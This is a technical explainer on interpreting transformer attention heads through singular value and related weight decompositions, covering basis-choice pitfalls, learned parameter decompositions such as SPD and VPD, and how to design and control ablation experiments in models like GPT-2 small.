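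The observed sparsity is some evidence that singular vectors match features. A feature at a random angle inside a block of ten directions would usually spread over most of them, so a head like 4.11, which mostly uses one direction, probably has a feature close to that direction. Inhibition head 8.6 is harder to judge because its six directions might be six features, or one or two features that the SVD has divided.

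Franco and Crovella argued that if a head's features are only nearly perpendicular, each feature is more likely to be a combination of a few singular vectors than a single one. This would let a head recognise more features than it has dimensions. One of their results fits this view well. They took the 12 directions that name mover 9.9 used most regularly and measured the length of each token's projection onto the space these directions span on the key side. The length cleanly separated names from other words. This result supports the 12-dimensional space as a representation of names, and rotating the vectors within that space would not change it.

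The later method of Franco and colleagues, which recomputes the full softmax, gives more support to single vectors. Most of the signals it traced from earlier components to attention heads used one singular direction. The researchers had a language model describe each signal and then judge whether the description fitted the contexts where the signal was strongest better than it fitted random contexts. In the IOI task, 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Here too the comparison is with random contexts, so a signal along a rotated direction from the same block might pass just as often.

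### Choices made before the decomposition

Even when a head's weights are fixed, researchers can write the same attention scores using several different QK matrices, each with its own singular vectors.

GPT-2's layer normalisation rescales each token vector as a whole and also multiplies every coordinate by its own learned scale. Franco and Crovella absorb these learned scales into the neighbouring weights.

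Moving the learned scales into the weights can rotate the singular vectors by a large angle. For example, a QK matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) has its first singular vector at 45 degrees to the first axis. If the learned scales are 2 and 1, the combined matrix has rows (6, 1) and (1, 1.5), and its first singular vector is at 12 degrees. Both matrices give the same scores when the original is applied to the input after scaling and the combined matrix to the input before scaling. The combined matrix is usually better for comparing heads in different layers, because its vectors describe directions in the residual stream before any layer's own scaling.

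**Biases.** With biases, a head's score before the division by 8 is

(xᵢW_Q + b_Q)(xⱼW_K + b_K)ᵀ

Every term containing the key bias b_K is the same for all keys, so the softmax cancels it. In a model like GPT-2, one could set b_K to any value without affecting attention. But changing b_K changes the singular vectors of the 769 × 769 matrix that includes the biases through an extra coordinate. Two heads that always attend identically could therefore yield different "features".

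Franco and colleagues' later method avoids this by moving the biases into the tokens. It adds a constant vector c to the query-side input, chosen so that cW_Q = b_Q, and does the same on the key side. The singular vectors then come from W_Q W_Kᵀ alone. This works if W_Q and W_K have full rank and are well-conditioned. Both conditions held in all three models they studied.

**Activation covariance.** Whether two features are perpendicular depends on how one measures angles, as *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out. For any invertible matrix A, replacing each input x by xA and the QK matrix W by A⁻¹WA⁻ᵀ leaves every score unchanged but generally changes the SVD. The usual SVD measures angles in the residual stream's own coordinates. One alternative is to measure them relative to how much real inputs vary, which means decomposing

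C_Q^½ W C_K^½

where C_Q and C_K are the covariance matrices of the inputs at query and key positions.

If the features occur independently and equally often, this rescaling makes the two singular values equal for W′, the head that separates two overlapping pairs perfectly. The gap between 1.41 and 0.82 came entirely from the overlap between x₁ and x₂, which the rescaling removes. If the two links instead have strengths of 2 and 1, the rescaled matrix has singular values in the ratio 2 to 1. Multiplying its u's by C_Q^½ then gives vectors exactly along x₁ and x₂, so the rescaling solves the problem in this case.

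Whitening can make singular vectors match the model's features only if the features vary independently and there are no more of them than dimensions. Otherwise they still overlap after whitening. The result also depends on the texts used to estimate the covariance, so it loses one of the main attractions of decomposing weights, which is that it needs no data.

**Rotary position encoding.** The rotations of the query and the key combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens, so the score before scaling is

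xᵢ W_Q R^(i−j) W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ

where R^(i−j) is the combined rotation for distance i − j. The head then has a different QK matrix for each distance.

The rotation acts on pairs of coordinates at different speeds. The fastest pair turns by one radian, or 57 degrees, per token, and the slowest barely turns at all. Suppose a head has only two dimensions, singular values of 2 and 1, a rotation of 0.4 radians per token, and a W_K that doesn't stretch anything. The singular values and the u's are the same at every distance, but the v's turn by 23 degrees per token. After four tokens, v₁ has turned by about 92 degrees and lies almost along the line where v₂ was. A label for v₁ that is correct at distance zero would be wrong four tokens away.

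Franco and colleagues' later method keeps a single matrix, W_Q W_Kᵀ, by applying the rotations to the tokens instead. Each head then needs only one SVD, but a feature's components along the singular vectors vary with the token's position.

The toy model suggests that training can limit this mismatch. In a version with rotary encoding and 16 positions, the researchers gave the head three pairs of features whose targets ignored distance and one pair whose target varied with it. Training put the first three pairs mostly in slowly rotating coordinates and the fourth in coordinates whose rotation speed matched its target's variation. All four pairs aligned with the singular vectors of the matrix for distance zero. That matrix is a natural choice for features that work at any distance, but a head that attends to the previous token uses the matrix for distance one.

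## Do other ways of splitting the weights avoid these limits?

Most of the SVD's problems arise because its directions must be perpendicular and are almost undetermined when singular values are nearly equal. Researchers have tried several other ways of splitting a head's computation, but those that don't require perpendicular directions depend on data and training settings.

| Method | Perpendicular directions? | What selects one answer | Data needed |
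|---|---|---|---|
| Eigendecomposition of a QK matrix's symmetric part | Yes | Distinct eigenvalues | None |
| Rotation to sparsity within a block | Yes | A chosen measure of sparsity | Usually a sample of text |
| Learned parameter decomposition | No | A training objective and its settings | Usually a large sample of text |
| Sparse dictionary of activations | No | A training objective and the dictionary's size | A large sample of text |

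### Negative eigenvalues in head 1.5

Head 1.5 in GPT-2 small attends from a word to other words of the same category, such as from "red" to "blue" or "cat" to "dog", but avoids the word itself, including earlier occurrences of it. Researchers replaced the output of each earlier component with its average and found that only the token embeddings and the first MLP mattered to this behaviour. They could therefore compute the head's score for any pair of words without running the whole model.

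To explain the pattern, they split the QK matrix W into a symmetric part, S = (W + Wᵀ)/2, and a skew-symmetric part, K = (W − Wᵀ)/2. For any vector x, xKxᵀ is zero, so a word's score with itself depends only on S. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors pₖ with real eigenvalues λₖ, and before the division by 8 its contribution to the score is

xSyᵀ = Σₖ λₖ(x·pₖ)(y·pₖ)

If x and y are the same, each term is λₖ(x·pₖ)², which is negative whenever λₖ is. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and "cat" has components 3 and 2 along the eigenvectors while "dog" has 3 and −2. The score of "cat" with itself is 9 − 4 = 5, but its score with "dog" is 9 + 4 = 13. The first direction represents what the animals share, and the second lowers the score of an exact match. An SVD can't separate these two directions because both singular values are 1, but the eigenvalues can because they differ in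 sign.

In head 1.5, S alone reproduced the pattern. The researchers then multiplied S's negative eigenvalues by 1.1, 0 and −0.5 and recomputed the scores. As the factor fell, words attended more to themselves but still attended to related words.

The algebra guarantees part of this result, since raising a negative eigenvalue to zero can never lower a word's score with itself. Negative eigenvalues are also common. The symmetric part of a single singular direction σuvᵀ has eigenvalues σ(u·v + 1)/2 and σ(u·v − 1)/2, and the second is negative unless u and v are identical. If a head's 64 query directions and 64 key directions are all independent, S has exactly 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. The researchers' count of 33 negative eigenvalues among 64 is therefore weak evidence of a special mechanism. The scores between related words survived the change, which is more informative. But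 the researchers edited a table of scores, so the experiment doesn't show how the suppression affects the model's predictions.

The eigendecomposition involves no random seed, but eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues are as unstable as singular vectors. The method also suits only some heads, because S gives the same score from x to y as from y to x. If a head links festivals to months in one direction only, S spreads the link over both directions.

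### Rotating a near-degenerate block

The weights barely determine the directions within a near-degenerate block, so a researcher can rotate them to make each input use as few as possible.

Suppose a block has two directions. One kind of text has components 2 and 2 along the u's, and another has 2 and −2. After a 45-degree rotation, the components are 2.83 and 0 for the first kind and 0 and −2.83 for the second. The squares of all four components still sum to 16, but the sum of their fourth powers rises from 64 to 128, so maximising that sum selects this rotation. Statisticians use a similar rule, called varimax, to make the results of factor analysis easier to read.

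Choosing the rotation that makes the inputs sparsest gives no unique answer if the inputs spread evenly in all directions, because every rotation then scores the same. A different sample of text or measure of sparsity may also favour a different rotation. Some rotation will make any single input perfectly sparse, so the result needs checking on text that wasn't used to choose the rotation. A rotation also can't recover features that overlap.

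One can also look for sparsity in the weights themselves. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan et al., 2026) builds weight matrices from factors with few non-zero entries, and one version of the method needs no data. Yan et al. can replace all the attention and MLP matrices in a model, but only after fine-tuning the non-zero entries, so the factors may not describe exactly the computation that the original weights performed.

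### Learning the parts

Learned parameter decomposition is based on the idea that a network needs only a few of its mechanisms for any one input. The goal is to split the weights into parts that are each inactive on most inputs. Ahmad and colleagues trained weights for fixed singular directions, whereas this method also learns the directions.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each of its components is a full set of weights for the network, and training has three objectives:

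1. Faithfulness: the components must add up to the original weights.
2. Minimality: for each input, gradients give an estimate of how much each component affects the output. The k components with the highest estimates must reproduce the output on their own.
3. Simplicity: a penalty on the components' singular values favours components of low rank that involve few layers.

APD needs a lot of memory because each component takes up as much as the whole network. The researcher also has to choose k in advance, and the results are very sensitive to that choice.

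Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoid both problems. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, which need not be perpendicular and can outnumber the matrix's rank. A training step works like this:

1. For each input, small networks predict the causal importance g of every subcomponent, from 0 if the model can do without it to 1 if the model needs all of it.
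2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, and runs the model with the resulting weights.
3. It adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions to reduce the loss

L = L_faith + β₁L_output + β₂L_layer + β₃Σgᵖ

L_faith is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. L_output measures how much the random multipliers change the model's output, and L_layer does the same with one layer altered at a time. The last term, where p is positive, rewards low importances.

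SPD has an advantage over an SVD on W′, the head that perfectly separates two overlapping pairs of features. W′ is a sum of two rank-one terms, one for each pair. A query that contains only x₁ has no component along the second term's reading vector, so removing that term changes nothing. But computing the same query's scores from the SVD requires both singular directions, the sum and the difference. SPD's loss is therefore lower for the two natural terms, even though their reading vectors are 120 degrees apart. If x₁ and x₂ always occurred together in varying proportions, both splits would require two parts, and the loss would not favour the natural one.

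### Known mechanisms in toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. In one, five features share two dimensions. SPD recovered all five from a rank-two matrix, with a mean cosine of 1.000 between the subcomponents and the true directions. It did equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions, and both results held across random seeds.

Another network uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. SPD split the neurons' input weights into 100 subcomponents, one per function, as APD had done. For the output weights, APD gave about one component per function, while SPD gave 50 subcomponents that were all active together, in effect a single block of rank 50.

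The researchers didn't know beforehand which answer was right. They favour SPD's answer and attribute APD's to a poor choice of k. But if β₃ is too high, SPD also splits the block into roughly one subcomponent per function, though its output error then rises. Even with a good β₃, the 50 subcomponents need not follow any particular basis, much like the vectors in a near-degenerate block. When the researchers spread the functions over two or three layers, the results also varied with the random seed.

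Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained to find an earlier marker and repeat the token after it. Every query and key matrix needed only one subcomponent. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, with about five active at a time, presumably because it had to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The decomposed model's output was almost identical to the original's, and SPD needed fewer parts than a truncated SVD to achieve this. However, the first layer's attention pattern was noticeably different from the original's, so a decomposition can reproduce a model's output without reproducing its internal computation.

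### Attention layers in a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a whole language model, with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads. Their method, VPD, makes two main changes to SPD. It searches for the multipliers that damage the output most, as well as drawing random ones, and it penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs. They added the penalty partly because some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one at each end of the same direction.

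Decomposing the model took about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter as many as training it. In the second attention layer, VPD used 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents. Each count is far below the 768 dimensions of each matrix, even though the method allows more subcomponents than dimensions.

VPD splits the four matrices separately. Doing this with an SVD would be unwise, because replacing W_V with W_V R and adjusting W_O to match changes the singular vectors of W_V but not the head's behaviour. A learned split can remain valid after this change. If W_V is a sum of terms q aᵀ, then W_V R is a sum of terms q(aᵀR) with the same reading vectors q, and removing any term has the same effect as before.

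Rotary position encoding is also less of a problem. If W_Q is a sum of terms q aᵀ and W_K a sum of terms k bᵀ, the score before scaling is

Σ (xᵢ·q)(aᵀR^(i−j) b)(k·xⱼ)

over all pairs of query and key subcomponents. The reading vectors q and k are the same at every distance, and only the middle factor changes.

Most of the query and key subcomponents had weight in all six heads. Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 interacted most strongly at short distances. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. If one job spans several heads, decomposing each head separately will split that job into parts.

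The same query subcomponent also interacts with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation and line breaks. Together they help several heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Removing the query subcomponent therefore disrupts attention to both boundaries and recent tokens. The pair of 316 and 329 is a better candidate for a subfunction. Bushnaq and colleagues found that subtracting only the pair's contribution from the scores also destroyed attention to recent tokens. It is still unclear whether attention to boundaries survives this subtraction.

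VPD's training consists largely of ablations, but it mainly checks that the output is preserved when unimportant parts are missing. A separate causal test is still needed to check that removing an important part affects one job and leaves the others alone.

Even the first check succeeds only partly. Keeping just the subcomponents with non-zero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to weaken supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the model's predictions diverged from the original's moderately after 20 search steps (a KL divergence of 0.83) and enormously after 320 (40.2). They don't think complete robustness is desirable, because such a search can exploit random interference between unused parts, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

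The results also depend on the penalty on importance. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. The number of subcomponents allowed matters less. Raising it from half to four times the usual number barely changed how many VPD used, although this doesn't show that the same subcomponents come back each time.

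### Sparse dictionaries of activations

Researchers can also split a head's output instead of its weights. For example, they could train a sparse autoencoder with 1,000 directions on the 64-dimensional output of a head in GPT-2 small. However, the learned directions cover only the sampled texts and don't explain why the head attended where it did.

Explaining attention requires dictionaries for the inputs at the query and key positions. The QK matrix then gives a score for every pair of query and key entries. Franco and colleagues used dictionaries with 24,576 entries for GPT-2 small, and at that size each head has about 600 million possible pairs.

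The answer can also depend on the dictionary's size. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on their model's MLPs. Transcoders are sparse dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. The number of entries in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, mainly because larger dictionaries split existing features into narrower ones. A larger dictionary for an attention head could split features in the same way.

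*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) combines a dictionary of residual-stream features with a split of the weights into rank-one components. Each dictionary entry switches one component on or off. The active components must reproduce the weight matrix's output on real text, but they need not add up to the matrix itself.

Cao and colleagues compared this method with VPD by giving a language model four texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. For an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B, it chose correctly 57% of the time with their components and 22% with VPD's, where guessing would give 20%. VPD needs careful tuning for each new model, so the gap may partly reflect how well VPD was tuned. The test also measures only whether the activating texts have something in common, which doesn't establish what a component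 does.

Their experiment on inhibition head 8.6 gives more direct evidence. After decomposing all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, they removed one query component and one key component from the head's weights. This strongly reduced the head's attention to the second "John" in the IOI task, so the pair contributes to the inhibition job. Showing that the pair is a subfunction would also require that the same edit leave the head's other jobs intact and reduce this attention more than removing other components of similar size does.

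## What does removing a direction show about its function?

The simplest causal test of a singular direction is to remove it from a running model and see what changes. If one direction of inhibition head 8.6 carries the signal to avoid "John", the name movers should attend more to "John" after that direction is removed. But removal can also make an irrelevant direction seem important, or fail to reveal that a direction matters.

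### Taking out one direction

To ablate direction k of an OV matrix W, replace W with W − σₖuₖvₖᵀ. Since uₖᵀW = σₖvₖᵀ, it is enough to edit the value weights:

W_V ← W_V − uₖ(uₖᵀW_V)

The head then ignores whatever its input has along uₖ. The same edit to W_Q removes a direction from a QK matrix.

On a given input, an OV direction writes σₖaₖvₖᵀ, where aₖ = x̄·uₖ is its coefficient. Replacing the coefficient with another number c adds σₖ(c − aₖ)vₖᵀ to the head's output. Removing the direction from the weights is equivalent to setting c to zero. The other common choices for c are the coefficient's mean over many texts and its value on one other text.

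The edit has to apply to the head's own output, because removing everything along vₖ from the residual stream would also remove what other components wrote there. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a related mistake in existing code for ablating whole heads. The code zeroed a 64-number slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had already mixed its 12 heads together. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

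### Zero, the mean, or another input

Replacing a direction's value with zero removes everything the direction writes, including any part that is the same in every text. Replacing it with the mean keeps the constant part and removes only the variation between texts. Replacing it with the value from another text substitutes variation that doesn't fit the sentence, which tests whether wrong information does harm.

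Two OV directions that Ahmad and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small give very different results under these three tests. The task is to complete sentences such as "So Mary is a very good athlete, isn't" with the right pronoun. Direction 11.7.SV0 is the top singular direction of head 11.7, counting from zero, and its token list starts with "herself" and "Her". Direction 10.9.SV0 has a similar list. The last three rows of the table, calculated from the averages above them, give the length of the change to the head's output in a typical "she" sentence.

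| | 11.7.SV0 | 10.9.SV0 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 22.07 | 9.15 |
| Average coefficient in "he" sentences | 0.755 | −0.273 |
| Average coefficient in "she" sentences | 0.774 | 0.652 |
| Change if zero replaces the coefficient | 17.1 | 6.0 |
| Change if the overall mean replaces it | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Change if the "he" average replaces it | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Zero-ablating 11.7.SV0 changes the output almost three times as much as zero-ablating 10.9.SV0, but mean-ablating 10.9.SV0 changes it about 20 times as much as mean-ablating 11.7.SV0. This is because 11.7.SV0 pushes towards feminine words by nearly the same amount whether the sentence is about David or Mary, so it carries almost no information about which pronoun is right. Zeroing it should still lower "she" relative to "he" in every sentence, so a researcher who tested only "she" sentences could easily conclude that the direction detects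 women.

Zero can also be a value that later components never normally receive. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that an unusual zero can act as a strong signal, and says the mean is arguably a better stand-in for missing information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses whichever constant damages the model least. Any extra damage from a different replacement then comes from giving later components misleading input, which the paper calls spoofing. Finding the best constant for a single direction takes little compute because only one number has to be tuned. For 11.7.SV0, that constant is presumably close to 0.76 and would do almost no damage.

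The choice of replacement matters even more when researchers keep a few components and replace all the others. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases when the other components were set to zero, but in only 3% when they were given values from other inputs. When the selected components were removed instead, the choice of replacement changed the results by only seven percentage points. According to the paper, most of what a model writes at a position lowers the score of the token it eventually predicts, so zeroing the other components helps the prediction for reasons unrelated to the components under study.

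Zero can also be the stricter replacement. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive because the reduced model needed more components to perform well than under mean ablation. A claim that a few directions are enough for a task should therefore come with results for at least two replacements.

### Attention moves elsewhere

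Removing an OV direction only subtracts its vector from the head's output, but removing a QK direction can change every attention weight. Suppose a QK direction contributes cⱼ to the attention score of key j. If the key's attention weight was αⱼ, removing the direction changes it to

αⱼ′ = αⱼe^(−cⱼ) / Σᵢ αᵢe^(−cᵢ)

A name mover might give "Mary" 60% of its attention, "John" 30% and "store" 10%, with one direction adding 1.5 to the score of "Mary" and nothing to the others. Removing that direction changes the weights to about 25%, 56% and 19%. The head now attends mostly to "John" and copies that name, even though its score is unchanged. Ablating the direction therefore measures the combined effect of less attention to "Mary" and more to "John".

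Removing one QK direction may also have almost no effect even when removing two has a large effect. Suppose a head has only two keys to attend to, and two directions each raise the first key's score by 4. The head gives the first key 99.97% of its attention with both directions, 98.2% with either one, and 50% with neither. The later method of Franco and colleagues accounts for this by removing directions until the attention weight falls below a threshold, recomputing the softmax after each removal.

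Removing all 64 directions makes every attention score equal, apart from any effect of the biases. The head isn't switched off, but spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) ablates heads by using this same uniform pattern. But if a direction keeps an idle head's attention on the first token, removing that direction can make the head start copying from the rest of the text.

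The three replacements also work differently here. If every key gets the same coefficient, whether zero or the mean, the softmax cancels the direction's contribution. On the query side, zero and the mean differ because the mean leaves the direction favouring the same keys, by an amount that no longer depends on the query.

### One component of an inhibition head

An early example of removing single directions is the 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues. They wanted to know how the inhibition heads in the IOI circuit pass their signal to name mover 9.9, and they started from Elhage and colleagues' composition score, the same measure that the projection kernel was compared with earlier:

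CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

The norms are Frobenius norms, W₁ is the OV matrix of the earlier head, and W₂ is the QK matrix of the later head. A high score means the earlier head writes to the subspace that the later head's queries read from. The scores for whole heads were mostly noise, and pairs known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

The researchers then scored each singular direction of the earlier head separately. When σuvᵀ replaces W₁, the singular value cancels and the score becomes ‖vᵀW₂‖ / ‖W₂‖. The score depends only on where the direction writes, so a component with a small singular value can score as high as one with a large value. A random direction in GPT-2 small scores about √(1/768), or 0.036. Component 8.6.2, the third singular direction of head 8.6, scored five standard deviations above that head's average, and each of the other inhibition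 heads also had one component that stood out.

To test these components, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero and measured the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%. The exception was head 7.3, where removing that component alone had little effect. They repeated the test for every component of each head, so the other 63 serve as a control. Most of the effect was in one or two components.

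Keeping only the best-composing component in each inhibition head lowered the inhibition score from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the one with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04. The larger drop is further evidence against ranking directions by singular value. The drop to 0.3 suggests that the best-composing components don't carry the whole signal.

A high composition score doesn't establish what a component does. Of all the components in earlier layers, component 8.3.0 composes most strongly with head 9.9, but removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to do something else. In sentences like "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gives the noun about 35% of its attention if the noun suits the verb and about 5% otherwise.

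Merullo and colleagues did not find such a channel for every known connection. They also tested key composition, where an earlier head writes what a later head's keys read, and no component of previous-token head 4.11 stood out in its score with induction head 5.5. One likely reason is that a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before, and that takes many directions. The inhibition signal can be much simpler. The researchers could make head 9.9 avoid either the first or the second name, whatever the names were, by replacing head 8.10's output with multiples of a single vector, the v of component 8.10.1. This experiment shows more about the signal's content than removing the component, which shows only that the component matters.

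### Learned masks over all directions

Ahmad and colleagues extended the idea from a few chosen components to the whole of GPT-2 small. Their method gives every singular direction of every attention and MLP matrix a mask mₖ between 0 and 1, keeps the model's weights fixed, and adjusts the masks to reduce

L = KL(p ‖ p_m) + λ Σₖ mₖ

The first term is the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and masked models, which is zero if they agree exactly. The second term adds a penalty for every direction kept. With λ = 0.00015, keeping a direction fully on reduces the total loss only if it lowers the divergence by more than about that amount.

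A mask of zero means something different for OV and QK matrices. For an OV matrix, the method runs the model on a second, corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer, and the head writes

Σₖ σₖ [mₖ(x̄·uₖ) + (1 − mₖ)(x̄′·uₖ)] vₖᵀ

where x̄′ comes from the corrupted prompt. Turning an OV direction off therefore replaces its coefficient with one from another input. For a QK matrix the mask only shrinks σₖ, so turning the direction off is zero ablation. Ahmad and colleagues avoid mixing in corrupted values there because the blended scores could suppress a useful direction by accident.

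They trained the masks separately for the IOI task, the pronoun task and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model has to complete "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy, masked and full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.70 and 0.79 |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 0.23 | 0.33 | not reported |
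| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.75 and 0.77 |

Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which both models rank the same token first. If so, the models' top tokens differ on almost a quarter of IOI prompts and two thirds of Greater-Than prompts. The Greater-Than figure may exaggerate the effect of masking, because many years are correct, and when a model spreads its probability over dozens of them, a small shift can change which comes first. The total probability the masked model puts on later years would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

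Keeping 9% of directions also leaves many to explain. The ranks of the matrices suggest that the masks can turn off about 37,000 directions in GPT-2 small, so the IOI result keeps about 3,200, roughly as many as 25 whole attention heads contain. This count includes every direction with a mask value above 0.01, even if the mask shrinks it considerably.

Ahmad and colleagues report that both random directions and those with the largest singular values did substantially worse than the selected ones. The paper's tables give no figures for either comparison, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The selected directions should have some advantage, because training chose the masks to minimise this same divergence, while the two alternatives were chosen without regard to the task. A harder test would compare the selected directions with ones chosen using data but no training, for example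 by ranking OV directions by how much their coefficients differ between the original and corrupted prompts.

Direction 11.7.SV0 shows why choosing by singular value (σ) fails. That rule would keep it before any other direction in the paper's table of gender and number directions, but its learned mask is 0.000013. Turning it off in a "he" sentence replaces a coefficient of about 0.755 with one of about 0.774, which changes the output by 0.4 units. Keeping the direction adds a penalty of λ and does almost nothing to separate the two pronouns, so training turns it off. Direction 10.9.SV0 separates them by 8.5 units and has a mask of 1.

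The masked model still receives about 17 units from 11.7.SV0 in every sentence, but the contribution comes from the corrupted prompt. The near-zero mask therefore doesn't show that the model can do without this direction. With zero ablation for OV matrices too, the direction might well have kept a high mask.

Differences in how much directions separate the two pronouns also don't fully explain their masks. Direction 6.3.SV30, whose token list is about "they" and "them", has a mask of 1, even though it differs between "he" and "she" sentences by only 0.38 units, slightly less than 11.7.SV0 does. It is five layers earlier, so more components can use what it writes, and the corrupted prompts may change it in ways that don't show up in the averages.

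The masks are also a poor guide to whether a given direction takes part in a task. If two directions have the same effect, the penalty favours keeping only one. On Greater-Than prompts, one QK direction of head 9.1 scores the final year token highest 91% of the time, but its mask is close to zero. Five other directions of the same head also favour that token and have masks of 1, so this one is probably dispensable. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their masks are trained for faithful output and don't establish the causal role of each direction. They therefore also swapped the coefficients of the pronoun directions between "he" and "she" sentences, a form of activation patching.

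### A holiday direction in Llama

Cho and colleagues removed single QK directions from Llama 3.2-1B. In head 11.25, they set the singular value of the second direction, the one with the holiday labels, to zero. This made the head's attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" much weaker. The paper shows similar cases for other heads.

The experiment confirms that the direction supports this link, but this is unsurprising because removing a direction that raises one key's score more than the others' has to lower that key's attention. The results are also limited to attention maps for selected sentences, with no averages or comparison with other directions. A stronger test would remove the head's first direction too, which the labels associate with places. Removing the holiday direction should not change attention in sentences about places, and removing the place direction should not change the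 link from "pumpkin" to "Halloween".

### When other components hide the effect

The rest of a model can make up for a missing part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might encourage other parts to compensate.

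The IOI circuit is the best-known case. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated the three name movers of GPT-2 small and measured how much each later head's contribution to the right answer rose. Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total compensation. These heads normally push down names that the model is already about to predict. With the name movers gone, there is less to push down, so the two heads lower the correct name less, which offsets part of the damage.

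*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much later components compensate for the removal of individual heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of ordinary text. If a head directly adds 1 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.3, later components have repaired the other 0.7. This repair occurred for many heads in later layers, though it was usually incomplete.

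The same comparison works for a single OV direction. Ignoring the final rescaling, its direct contribution to "Mary" over "John" is σₖaₖ times the dot product of vₖ with the difference between the two names' unembedding vectors. If removing the direction causes a much smaller drop than this, a later component has probably compensated. Researchers can also measure the effect inside the head or at the next head, before most of the compensation can happen. Merullo and colleagues did this when they measured head 9.9's attention rather than the model's answer.

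Researchers can test for backups that do the same job in parallel by removing directions in combination. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) does this with whole heads, removing each of the 31 non-empty subsets of five selected heads. Doing the same with the main components of the four inhibition heads would take only 15 tests, and it might explain why removing the main component of head 7.3 had so little effect.

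### Controls for general damage

Any large enough change to a model will harm it, so a drop in performance means little without a comparison. The most common comparison is removing a random direction. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) found that removing random directions had little or no effect compared with removing the targeted ones. But a random direction in a high-dimensional space accounts for very little of any activation, so removing it should have little effect anyway.

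*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) studies models whose training collapses when attention runs at low numerical precision. Removing three leading QK singular directions from each weight update suppressed the collapse, but removing three random directions didn't. The random directions contained almost none of the update, so the difference could have come from the amount removed rather than the choice of directions. The researchers therefore added a control that removed the same amount as in the first test, but from outside the three leading directions.

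A control for an OV ablation can match the size of the ablation's effect in the same way. On each input, the ablation changes the head's output by a vector of length σₖ|c − aₖ|, so the control adds a vector of that length in a random direction within the 64 dimensions the head writes to. For a QK direction, one could shuffle the changes in the keys' scores among the keys.

Other directions in the same head are a stricter control because training has shaped them too. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) applies the same principle to whole heads. It disrupts the QK weights of heads that seem to help Pythia models resolve ambiguous words, then compares the damage with the effect of disrupting other heads in the same layer. For singular directions, the fairest control is another direction whose removal changes the head's output or attention by a similar amount.

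Even a good random control doesn't show that the damage is specific to one task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the important heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own components generally hurt accuracy on that task more than removing random components matched in number and type, but removing another task's components hurt it about as much. The average difference between removing a task's own components and removing another task's was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of selecting components and 5.4 with another.

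Huang had the same problem with GPT-2 small. Huang selected five heads on one set of word-copying prompts and tested them on another. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of heads had as large an effect. But removing the selected heads also hurt performance on an arithmetic task, and in a larger rerun the extra harm to copying, compared with arithmetic, was no greater than random heads often produce (p = 0.27). In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the extra harm to copying was clear.

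GPT-2 small gets none of these arithmetic problems right, so accuracy alone would have shown no damage. Log-probability can still fall when accuracy is zero, and it can show a loss of confidence when accuracy is near 100%.

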